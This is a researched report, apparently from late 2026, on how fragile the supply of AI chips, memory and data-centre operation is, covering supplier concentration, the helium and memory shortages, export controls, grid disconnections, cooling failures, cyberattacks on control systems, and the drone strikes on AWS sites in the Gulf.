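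Advanced processor wafers also became scarcer. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were full in the second quarter of 2026, partly because Apple was building up stock for new iPhones. On its October results call, TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply, that 2027 would be tighter than 2026, and that chipmaking equipment was also in short supply, according to the Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). TSMC had a reason to stress strong demand, because it was reassuring investors who feared that AI spending would slow, but it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment this year.

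The packaging shortage probably eased, though not everyone agrees on what replaced it as the main limit on supply. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the consultancy newsletter techsoda (2026), argues that in the first half of 2026 the limit moved from capacity to certification, meaning which suppliers a customer had approved. In October, TSMC's finance chief still described demand for CoWoS, the company's advanced packaging, as strong (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Overall, memory looks like the tightest layer in 2026, followed closely by advanced wafers.

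### What a concentration index shows and misses

Akimitsu compared AI models with packaging using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of suppliers' squared percentage shares. Squaring gives large suppliers more weight than small ones. A market split equally among n suppliers scores 10,000/n, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

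For HBM in the second quarter of 2026, the index is 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913. This is more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, and as concentrated as a market with about 2.6 equal firms. The published shares add up to 101 because of rounding, so the true figure may be slightly lower. A year earlier the index was 64² + 15² + 21² = 4,762, so the market seems to have become safer.

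Measured concentration depends on how suppliers are grouped. Samsung and SK Hynix are both South Korean, so a war or a change in South Korean law could affect both. If their shares are combined, the concentration index rose over the same year, from about 6,700 to about 7,100, because Micron lost market share.

The same regrouping raises the index for accelerators. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists the computing power that five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Nvidia had about 66%, Google 22%, AMD and Amazon 5% each, and Huawei 3%. The index is about 4,800 when these shares are grouped by designer and about 9,400 when they are grouped by manufacturer, because TSMC makes the processors for every designer except Huawei, which relies mainly on SMIC.

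| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models (Akimitsu's figure) | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | 2,800 | 3.6 |
| HBM by company, second quarter of 2026 | 3,900 | 2.6 |
| Accelerators by designer, late 2025 | 4,800 | 2.1 |
| HBM by suppliers' home country, second quarter of 2026 | 7,100 | 1.4 |
| Accelerators by chipmaker, late 2025 | 9,400 | 1.1 |
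| EUV machines | 10,000 | 1 |

Regrouping the shares still does not show whether suppliers could fail together. All three HBM makers ship their stacks to TSMC, so a halt on its packaging lines would leave them with memory that few customers could use. Losing ASML would hurt them more slowly, since their existing EUV machines would keep running until they needed parts or servicing. The newest memory, HBM4, can add another dependence on TSMC. The bottom chip in each stack, called the base die, controls the memory above it. Samsung's foundry makes base dies, but SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC.

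Some invented probabilities show how much a shared supplier matters. If each HBM maker had a 5% chance of a long halt in any year, and the halts were unrelated, the chance of all three stopping in the same year would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three also depended on one company with a 1% annual chance of a long halt, the chance of losing all three would rise to just over 1 in 100, about 80 times higher. The index would be 3,913 in both cases.

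The index also leaves out spare capacity. If SK Hynix stopped production, Samsung and Micron would have to double their combined output to fill the gap. With idle factories, that might take a few months, but both companies have sold what they can make, and most new factories are two years away.

Finally, the index measures concentration only among sellers. Nvidia bought about 46% of the world's HBM in 2024 and 69% in 2025, so a smaller chip designer has three possible suppliers and competes with one very large buyer for their output. Epoch AI reports that, to secure their supply, major customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines, which few smaller designers could afford.

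## What has interrupted the supply of chips and memory?

Wars, export rules, earthquakes, a factory fire and a buying boom have interrupted the supply of chips or the materials used to make them. The 2026 Gulf war is the best test of how well anyone can predict the effects, because specialists published helium forecasts within days of the first strikes and there are now nine months of evidence to check them against.

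### Helium and gas from Qatar

Iran attacked Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and production there stopped in early March 2026. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar supplied about 63 million of the 190 million cubic metres produced worldwide in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry helium, according to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*.

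Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductors, says in CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* that 40% to 50% of the machines in its factory use helium, and that the factory would have to shut down without it. Asian chipmakers looked more exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

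In March, Tom's Hardware expected chip factories to feel the shortage within weeks. Helium consultant Phil Kornbluth compared the shortage to a "tsunami" that was still far offshore. G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, predicted little effect on chip sales because chipmakers' purchasing staff had always solved such problems quickly.

Hutcheson's forecast has held so far. Ten weeks into the helium shortage, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production, though one manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin each quarter. The update is a self-assessment, and sales figures can hide a fall in output when prices are rising. But Samsung's and SK Hynix's production lines were running without a break in November, according to Korea JoongAng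 Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*.

The gloomier forecasts were more accurate about the helium market itself. Kornbluth thought it "highly unlikely" that production would restart within six weeks, and TrendForce (2026) reported that Ras Laffan was still largely offline in April. Spot prices rose by 40% to 100% within weeks and had tripled by October. The "two-week clock" in the headline sounds worse than Kornbluth's warning that after about two weeks gas distributors might have to move equipment and approve new suppliers. Buyers did have to switch suppliers. In *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, Wang (2026) found from customs data that the United States had become the leading source for all three by July.

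Chipmakers use only about a fifth of the world's helium, which partly explains why their factories kept running. After a third of world supply was lost, the rest was still more than three times what they needed, if it was pure enough and could reach them. Kornbluth told Fortune (2026) that suppliers ration helium by importance and that a full-blown crisis was unlikely. Less favoured customers had a harder time, including a University of Chicago laboratory that one supplier offered half of what it had used the year before.

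Recycling also helped TSMC, which recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, so its stocks last five to ten times as long as they otherwise would. Samsung and SK Hynix probably had several months of helium in stock, and both signed long-term contracts for more.

The purity requirement makes the helium supply vulnerable. Rich Brooke, a former executive at the gas supplier Air Liquide, told CBS News that Asian chipmakers had traditionally approved only two sources, Qatar and Exxon in the United States. American helium exports have risen 70% since the war began, but most American helium comes from one plant in Wyoming, and how long the extra supply lasts depends partly on how much suppliers can still draw from underground stores. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) describes the shift as replacing one dependence with another. The attack also led to restrictions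 in another country, as China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July to protect its own users, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East* (Hsiao, 2026).

Gas was potentially the more urgent problem. Taiwan generates more than 40% of its electricity from imported liquefied natural gas (LNG), and the law requires importers to keep only around 11 days' supply. Damage at Ras Laffan will keep about 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity out of use for three to five years, according to EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026). In the autumn, brokers guessed that LNG shipments through Hormuz were at about a fifth of their pre-war level. But prices were already falling, because Canada, the United States and Malaysia had raised output and high prices had reduced demand, according to The Maritime Executive's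 *LNG Prices Fall From 2026 Highs* (2026). There is no sign that a lack of gas stopped chip production in Taiwan or South Korea, since TSMC's advanced lines were full in the second quarter and the Korean memory lines were busy in November.

### The memory shortage

The memory shortage came from market demand rather than an attack, a policy or an accident. AI companies wanted more memory than the industry could make, and manufacturers moved production towards the higher-earning kinds that AI data centres buy (IDC, 2025), which left less for phones and PCs.

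In December 2026, IDC estimated that long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the flash memory used for storage (reported in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30%*). AI orders alone may therefore account for less than half.

Average DRAM prices rose 47% in the second quarter and NAND prices 63%, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, Samsung's memory sold for about 3.7 times its average price in 2025. Phone makers suffered most, shipping 22% fewer phones in the third quarter, a record fall, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Cheap phones are disappearing because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about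 180 million in 2027.

Forecasters badly underestimated the memory shortage. In December 2025 IDC expected phone shipments to fall by 0.9% in 2026 (Tuoi Tre News, *IDC sees global smartphone shipments dipping in 2026 as memory costs bite*, 2025). By August 2026 it expected a fall of 16.7% (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026), and in December it settled on 14%. In February Popal and Jeronimo (2026) thought memory prices would stabilise by mid-2027, but IDC now expects no relief before the second half of 2028.

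The memory shortage did far more damage than the helium shock, though the helium shock was more dramatic. Helium buyers could draw on stocks, recycling and another large producer. Memory makers were already running at full capacity, and a new factory takes years to build.

Buyers protected themselves mainly with long-term contracts. Samsung has signed them with 10 major customers and is negotiating with 10 more, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). These contracts do not increase the supply of memory, so they shift the shortage to buyers without contracts.

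The manufacturers disagree about when the memory shortage will end. Samsung expects a tight market through 2028. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has sold its DRAM and HBM through 2029 and expects the shortage to last until 2030. Both companies gain if investors and customers believe in a long shortage. Investors are less sure, and both companies' shares have fallen to about half their peaks, partly because of fears of oversupply. Both companies also state that customers' contracted volumes can change.

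### China's controls on minerals

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in retaliation for wider American controls on chip technology. It added export controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and widened them that October. After the two countries agreed to a truce, China suspended the minerals ban and the October rare earth rules for a year from November 2025.

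China has since extended both suspensions, but only briefly. The minerals ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, and the pause on the additional rare earth controls lasts until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Exporters still need licences, and China still prohibits sales to American military users, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). American buyers can therefore count on supply for about two months at a time, which is too short a period to base a decision about building a refinery on.

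The ban does not seem to have stopped American chip production. AI processors are made of silicon, while gallium is used mostly in power electronics, radio chips and optical parts. Traders also got around the ban. Reuters reported in 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico. The controls had more effect on diplomacy, and The Straits Times credits them with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

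### American controls on chips and tools

The United States deliberately interrupts China's supply and tries to make the interruption last. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China. In October 2022, Washington restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and a broad range of chipmaking tools. SMIC still made 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines by exposing each layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

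Brackett concludes that the controls have slowed China's AI industry without crippling it. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, licensed sales of the more powerful H200 in early 2026, and tightened the rules again in November.

Until 19 November, TSMC could decide for itself whether a Chinese customer's design fell below the American limits. Since then it has had to presume that these customers' advanced chips are restricted. TSMC has told affected customers that it will halt orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtain a licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Chinese designers can generally still order older 28- and 40-nanometre chips that don't use HBM or advanced packaging.

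The rule has already affected companies outside AI. TSMC and Samsung paused some deliveries of phone chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held shipments for some designers outside China while it checked their compliance. It is too early to measure the lost output.

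Earlier chip controls mainly restricted the flow of new hardware, but this rule also covers machines already in use. A data centre anywhere in the world needs American permission to provide a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (the measure of chip speed in American export rules) from covered chips, which is about 760 H100s. The requirement can apply to chips a foreign operator installed long before it took on such a customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

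### Earthquakes and a factory fire

Accidents and natural disasters have caused shorter interruptions, at least when they damaged one site and left its suppliers intact. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024, the strongest there in 25 years. TSMC reported that more than 70% of its equipment was working again within 10 hours and that its factories had fully recovered by the end of the third day. It lost about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million), mostly in ruined wafers and materials, and expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. A smaller earthquake in January 2025, nearer its advanced factories in Tainan, cost it about NT$5.3 billion.

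Recovering from a fire can take much longer. In March 2021 an electrical fault started a fire in a Japanese factory owned by Renesas, which makes chips for cars. The fire damaged a small part of the clean room and about two dozen machines. Renesas restarted some production after four weeks but needed about 100 days to return to its previous output. This happened during a global chip shortage that had already slowed car production.

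### Estimates for Taiwan

A war or blockade around Taiwan would be far worse than any of these interruptions, because AI depends heavily on TSMC. The best-known estimates of the damage cover the whole economy.

| Study | Scenario | Estimated cost | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade that halts Taiwan's trade | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk | Direct disruption only, leaving out sanctions and other knock-on effects |
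| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | About 5% of world output in the first year, roughly $5 trillion | Lost chips, disrupted shipping, tariffs and falling markets |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Invasion that draws in the United States | About 10% of world output, roughly $10 trillion | The same channels, with larger shocks |

The range comes mostly from these assumptions. Rhodium's figure includes up to $1.6 trillion a year in lost revenue for companies that need Taiwanese chips, and it counts activity at risk rather than lost output. Both studies also predate most of the AI spending boom, so they probably understate what a halt would cost now. Neither shows how long replacing TSMC's factories would take, though TSMC's new Tainan factory will need nearly two years even in peacetime.

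### A 12-month halt

A three-month halt in new chips would leave the world about a fifth short of the computing power it would otherwise have had. This assumes that the installed total would have grown 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate for newly sold chips, and that no old chips fail during the halt. After a 12-month halt, the total would still be 1 instead of 2.5, a shortfall of 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%.

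Changing the assumptions moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumption | Shortfall after 12 months |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold growth, complete halt, no retirements | 60% |
| As above, but a tenth of installed capacity is retired | 64% |
| As above, with no retirements, but chips already past the blocked step keep arriving for ten weeks | 52% |
| Half of new supply stops | 30% |
| Complete halt, with 4.6-fold growth | 78% |

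The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of capacity to run AI agents, which has grown faster than raw computing power because newer chips are better suited to running them. The ten weeks is Epoch AI's figure for the lag between processor and sale.

If factories restarted after the halt at their old output and then grew at the old rate, total computing power would stay a year behind its original path, and 60% below it, until growth sped up. An organisation that planned to run the same amount of AI work next year could keep using its existing machines, but one that planned to run 2.5 times as much would have only 40% of the computing power it needed.

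## What can shut down a running AI data centre?

If chip production halted, installed machines would keep running as long as they had electricity and cooling. Since 2024, a failed part on a power line, badly drained cooling towers, Iranian drones and the electrical demands of AI have stopped data centres, pushed them onto backup power or damaged their equipment.

Power problems are still the leading cause of data centre outages that do real harm, according to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026), which summarises the data centre consultancy's surveys and incident records. About one operator in ten said its last outage had serious or severe effects. The number of outages per site fell for the fifth year in a row.

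### How power reaches a rack

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because delivering the same power then takes less current, so the lines lose less energy as heat. Transformers at or near the data centre lower the voltage, usually in more than one step. Switchgear, a bank of heavy circuit breakers, divides the supply among the halls and cuts off any branch that develops a fault. Power supplies then convert the current into the low-voltage form that chips use.

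An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) protects the servers when the grid voltage drops. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the main designs in its incident review *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. Both rely on batteries that last just long enough to start a backup generator. Other sites use a spinning flywheel, which keeps the current flowing while a diesel engine starts.

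After a brief dip in voltage, battery systems usually return to the grid by themselves, while flywheel systems usually stay on diesel until someone switches them back by hand.

Backup equipment can also fail and cause an outage. Uptime Institute found that most serious power outages involved a UPS, a generator or a transfer switch, the device that moves a site between the grid and its generators.

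### When data centres leave the grid together

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. The line's automatic controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each one correctly in less than a tenth of a second. Each short circuit cut nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal, and data centres with a combined demand of about 1,500 MW switched to backup power.

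Most of the data centres stayed off the grid because of a setting that counts voltage dips. NERC found that some sites switch to backup after a set number of dips, typically three in one minute, and stay there until staff reconnect them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, a NERC slide presentation, counts about 60 data centre connections at 25 to 30 substations, with losses of 2 to 85 MW each.

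The backup systems worked as their owners intended, but power stations were suddenly producing more than customers were using, which raised the grid's voltage and frequency and put everyone else on it at risk. In 2024 the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back down by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC judged that the event caused no significant problems but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

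These losses have grown. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, recorded a similar loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026, the largest in its history. In the 2026 event, a mechanical failure took a line out of service and 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 minutes allowed.

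Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for dozens of data centres disconnecting at once. The data centres belong to separate companies, but many used similar protective settings, so one fault disconnected them all. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks the data centres disconnect too early. Their owners have little reason to wait, since an unnecessary switch to diesel costs them far less than a hall of crashed servers.

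Regulators have moved from advice towards binding rules:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | NERC sets up a task force on large electricity users |
| January 2025 | NERC publishes its review of the Virginia event |
| September 2025 | NERC issues a Level 2 alert with recommended practices |
| May 2026 | NERC issues a Level 3 alert, its highest, with seven "essential actions" |
| July 2026 | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) orders NERC to write enforceable standards |
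| October 2026 | Draft standards pass a NERC ballot |
| November 2026 | NERC submits proposals to FERC |
| 31 December 2026 | FERC's deadline for the first standards |
| 1 March 2027 | FERC's deadline for a plan covering further standards |

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) covers most of the steps up to July. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* lists FERC's deadlines, and Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports the November filing.

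In its May alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks grid companies to collect each data centre's UPS and protection settings, simulate how the site will behave in a fault, test it before it opens and install recorders to capture its behaviour. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the actions.

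NERC had good reason to ask for the settings. It had examined 33,282 MW of operating data centres, and planners' models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied that any guidance should reflect the equipment's technical limits and not single out one industry.

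The first standards will not set limits on the voltage dips that a data centre must ride through. PJM expects those limits only in 2027. The standards may also miss many sites. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC was considering rules for computing sites of 20 MW or more in May, but that the October draft covers loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or above. The connections that dropped off in 2024 lost about 25 MW each on average (1,500 ÷ 60). Some belonged to larger sites, but the October threshold might still have excluded a good part of the lost load.

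### How fast a hall overheats

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. In an air-cooled hall, fans blow air through the servers and then over coils of cold water. Liquid-cooled racks mostly skip this step. In both cases, pumps carry the warmed water to chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, or to cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating some of the water. The fans, pumps and chillers all run on electricity. Many sites do not put the chillers on batteries because they draw so much power, so after a power cut the hall has no working chillers until the generators start and the chillers restart.

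Suppose the cooling stops completely in an air-cooled hall that draws 10 MW and contains 10,000 cubic metres of air. At about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the air weighs about 12,000 kilograms. Each kilogram takes about 1,000 joules to warm by 1°C, so warming all the air by 1°C takes about 12 million joules. The servers release 10 million joules every second, so the air warms by about 0.8°C a second and would go from 25°C to 45°C in about 24 seconds.

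Real halls take longer to heat up because the equipment absorbs heat as well as the air. If the hall contains 100 racks weighing 1.4 tonnes each, and their metal takes about 500 joules per kilogram to warm by 1°C, the racks can absorb nearly six times as much heat as the air for each degree of warming. Many sites also keep a tank of chilled water for emergencies. The table adds the racks and then the chilled water.

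| What absorbs the heat | Heat needed to warm it by 1°C | Time to warm by 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| Air only | 12 million joules | 24 seconds |
| Air and 140 tonnes of racks | 82 million joules | Under 3 minutes |
| Air, racks and 100 cubic metres of water | About 500 million joules | About 17 minutes |

The last two rows are optimistic because they assume that heat spreads evenly and that pumps and fans keep moving it. In practice, the chips heat up long before the outer parts of the rack do. However, servers slow down or switch themselves off as they get hot, which reduces the heat they produce, and the floor and walls absorb some of it. In a liquid-cooled rack, the margin depends mostly on whether the pumps keep running, because the rack holds little coolant.

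A partial failure gives the staff much more time. CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, runs its markets from a data centre in Aurora, Illinois. The data centre's operator first told clients about cooling problems at 4:19 a.m. on 27 November 2025, about 12 hours before the outage, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025).

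A cooling failure at a data centre run by CyrusOne stopped CME trading in everything from gold to interest rates for more than 10 hours, although the building never lost power. *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (Energy Connects, 2025) reports CyrusOne's admission that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system. According to CME, the first attempts at a repair made the problem worse, and several chillers then failed.

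CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to use it because its information suggested a short outage. Moving a live exchange is risky, so the decision may have been sensible at the time, but it meant the backup was only useful if someone correctly estimated the repair time. CyrusOne restored cooling partly by bringing in extra equipment, and has since changed its cold-weather procedures and added engineers on site. In Uptime Institute's records, failure to follow procedures is the leading factor in outages that involve human error.

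CME's data centre was not an AI site, but similar faults have since hit companies that rent out AI hardware. In May 2026 an AWS data centre in Virginia overheated and servers there lost power. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost core functions for more than five hours and that CME was also affected. SageMaker, the AWS service for building and running AI models, was among the last to recover. On 20 November, CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, shut down some of its computers to reduce heat during a cooling fault, according to *CoreWeave* (2026) on the outage tracker outages.live.

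### Equipment damaged by AI's own demand

During the training of a large model, thousands of GPUs calculate and pause together, so a site's power draw can rise and fall enormously within seconds or less. An ordinary data centre has a steadier load because its many customers are doing unrelated things. In *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* (Bloomberg, 2026), Malik reported that these swings were wearing out batteries, generators and cooling equipment far sooner than expected.

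Malik interviewed more than three dozen power specialists. Several described small gas engines whose cranks had broken off. One person said that gas turbines at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had cracked and that batteries had since been installed to smooth the load. SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond to Bloomberg. A British supplier of hydrogen power described cracked turbines at much smaller sites in the UK. At some sites, operators had to replace the smoothing batteries within months or even weeks.

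A former Tesla executive, Drew Baglino, told Malik that a 1-gigawatt site may draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second. Baglino's company is developing equipment to manage such fluctuations, and several of the other people Malik quotes also sell remedies. The claim that some sites are running only about 80% of the time, which would mean about 73 days offline a year, comes from one unnamed person who works on financing them. With so few named sites, this evidence can't show how common the damage is, but engineers from different parts of the industry described the same problem, and Uptime Institute, which doesn't sell batteries or turbines, also reported the early replacements.

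Operators can smooth the load with batteries, capacitors or flywheels. They can also keep the GPUs busy with dummy calculations during pauses, which wastes electricity. Several of Malik's sources said new sites were installing too little smoothing equipment because their owners were in a hurry. A planned 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas has added engineering time to its schedule, and its power will now arrive in 2028 instead of 2027.

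The swings can spread beyond the site. Sreemant Roy of Schneider Electric, which makes power equipment, told Malik that a data centre can set up slow oscillations in the grid that damage machinery connected elsewhere. A training run could therefore damage equipment at a neighbouring factory or another data centre.

### Attacks on control systems

A control system is the set of computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, chillers and switchgear. Sensors report temperatures and flows, and small industrial computers respond by opening valves or changing pump speeds. Some of these systems are connected to the internet so that maintenance contractors can check the readings remotely. Anyone who gets control of the cooling can stop an AI system without access to its servers or its model.

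A large attack of this sort hit French supermarkets on the night of 11 October 2026. Intruders reached the controllers that contractors use to monitor refrigerators remotely and changed their settings, which started long defrosting cycles. The next morning, a manager in Normandy found freezers heating at 40°C, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. AFP's *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attack affected 700 stores and that Paris prosecutors confirmed it had also started fires. The head of the Intermarché chain estimated the damage at tens of millions of euros, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety. Místo krádeže peněz zničili potraviny za miliony*. No group had claimed responsibility by the time of that report.

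Danfoss, the Danish maker of some of the affected controllers, said that most of the compromised devices were old models that no longer received security updates. The security company Claroty had disclosed flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers in August, and Danfoss had prepared an update. Nobody has confirmed that the attackers used those flaws, and investigators also looked at equipment from other makers.

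The stores belonged to rival chains, which would not normally fail on the same night. But their controllers were similar and could be reached in a similar way, so the attack was a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several supposedly independent organisations or backups. Two AI providers in different buildings, or one provider with two sites, could share this weakness if they use the same make of controller and the same maintenance contractor.

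The comparison with a supermarket is limited, because a large data centre has engineers on site day and night, many more sensors, and servers that shut down before they burn. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also attributes that year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, call the controllers in power and cooling systems an under-appreciated channel for attack, though they describe no incident in which anyone used it against a data centre. The French case makes their warning more credible, because the attackers damaged hundreds of sites in one night without physical access.

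### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

The Iranian drones that damaged Amazon's data centres in March 2026 directly hit two of the three availability zones in the United Arab Emirates. The third kept running, though some of its services suffered indirectly. Customers in the region had trouble with rented servers, storage, databases and the console they use to manage them, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Amazon tried to restore its main storage and database services first, because many others depend on them. It used software fixes where it could, but said some services would have to wait for building repairs.

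The first strike in Bahrain damaged one zone. AWS began recommending that customers move their work to other regions, and most did so before April, when the loss of a second zone made the whole Bahrain region unavailable. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS told customers that it could not restore access to Bahrain, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

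| Location | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE, one zone | AWS cannot restore data or resources held only there |
| UAE, other two zones | AWS is still working on recovery |
| Bahrain | AWS has tried every option for recovering what customers had not moved, and will give an update in early 2027 |

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes a permanent loss of customer data in both countries. Customers with no copy elsewhere lost their data for good, although in March they had seemed to face only a long interruption. Most customers recovered by restoring backups in other regions or copying data they could still reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The article also reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the first attack. Iranian state media claimed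 that the missiles had destroyed it.

AWS said in its September notice that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Having several zones protects customers from a fire, a flood or a failed transformer, which would usually affect only one zone. It is much less effective against an enemy who can reach the whole area and target several buildings.

Zones remain useful despite the strikes. One UAE zone kept running in March while its neighbours were on fire or without power, and AWS moved traffic to other zones during the Virginia overheating in May. But an organisation that scores the loss of a whole region as almost impossible because the region has three zones is relying on an assumption that failed in Bahrain within about two months. The customers who kept their data had copies in another region or made them after the warning in March.

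Data centres outside the Gulf are also at risk. In October 2026 a drone strike hit one in Vladimir belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. The United Arab Emirates is considering underground data centres, which would cost more but be harder to hit.

### Gladstone AI's estimate

Harris and Harris argue that a far cheaper attack than one by a state with a large arsenal, such as Iran, could also stop a major AI site. They estimate that someone could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months with $20,000 to $30,000. These figures have spread widely, but the evidence for them is weaker than their precision suggests.

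Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officials and data centre executives. In November 2024 they and a team of former special forces and intelligence staff visited a data centre that housed AI hardware for a large cloud company. One former soldier thought an attack that could destroy a key part of such a site would cost less than $20,000. When the visitors asked how long it would take to get back online, the site's head of security said, "A year? Six months at least."

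So the headline estimate combines one person's opinion about the cost with another's about the repair. Both had relevant experience and were speaking about a real building. But nobody tested the attack, and Harris and Harris name neither the people nor the site. They also blacked out the method and equipment at the request of people they interviewed. Publishing those details would have been irresponsible, but without them outside engineers cannot check whether the attack would work, whether the site had spare capacity or whether staff could have kept part of it running.

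The estimated budget for the attack seems to cover only equipment. It leaves out the planning, the people and the risk of getting caught, which for most attackers would outweigh the price of the equipment. The $2 billion is the value of the whole site, most of which would survive. If the owner expected to use the hardware for five years, losing six months of use would waste about a tenth of its value, or $200 million, plus whatever the owner lost by delaying its work. That is still thousands of times the estimated budget for the attack.

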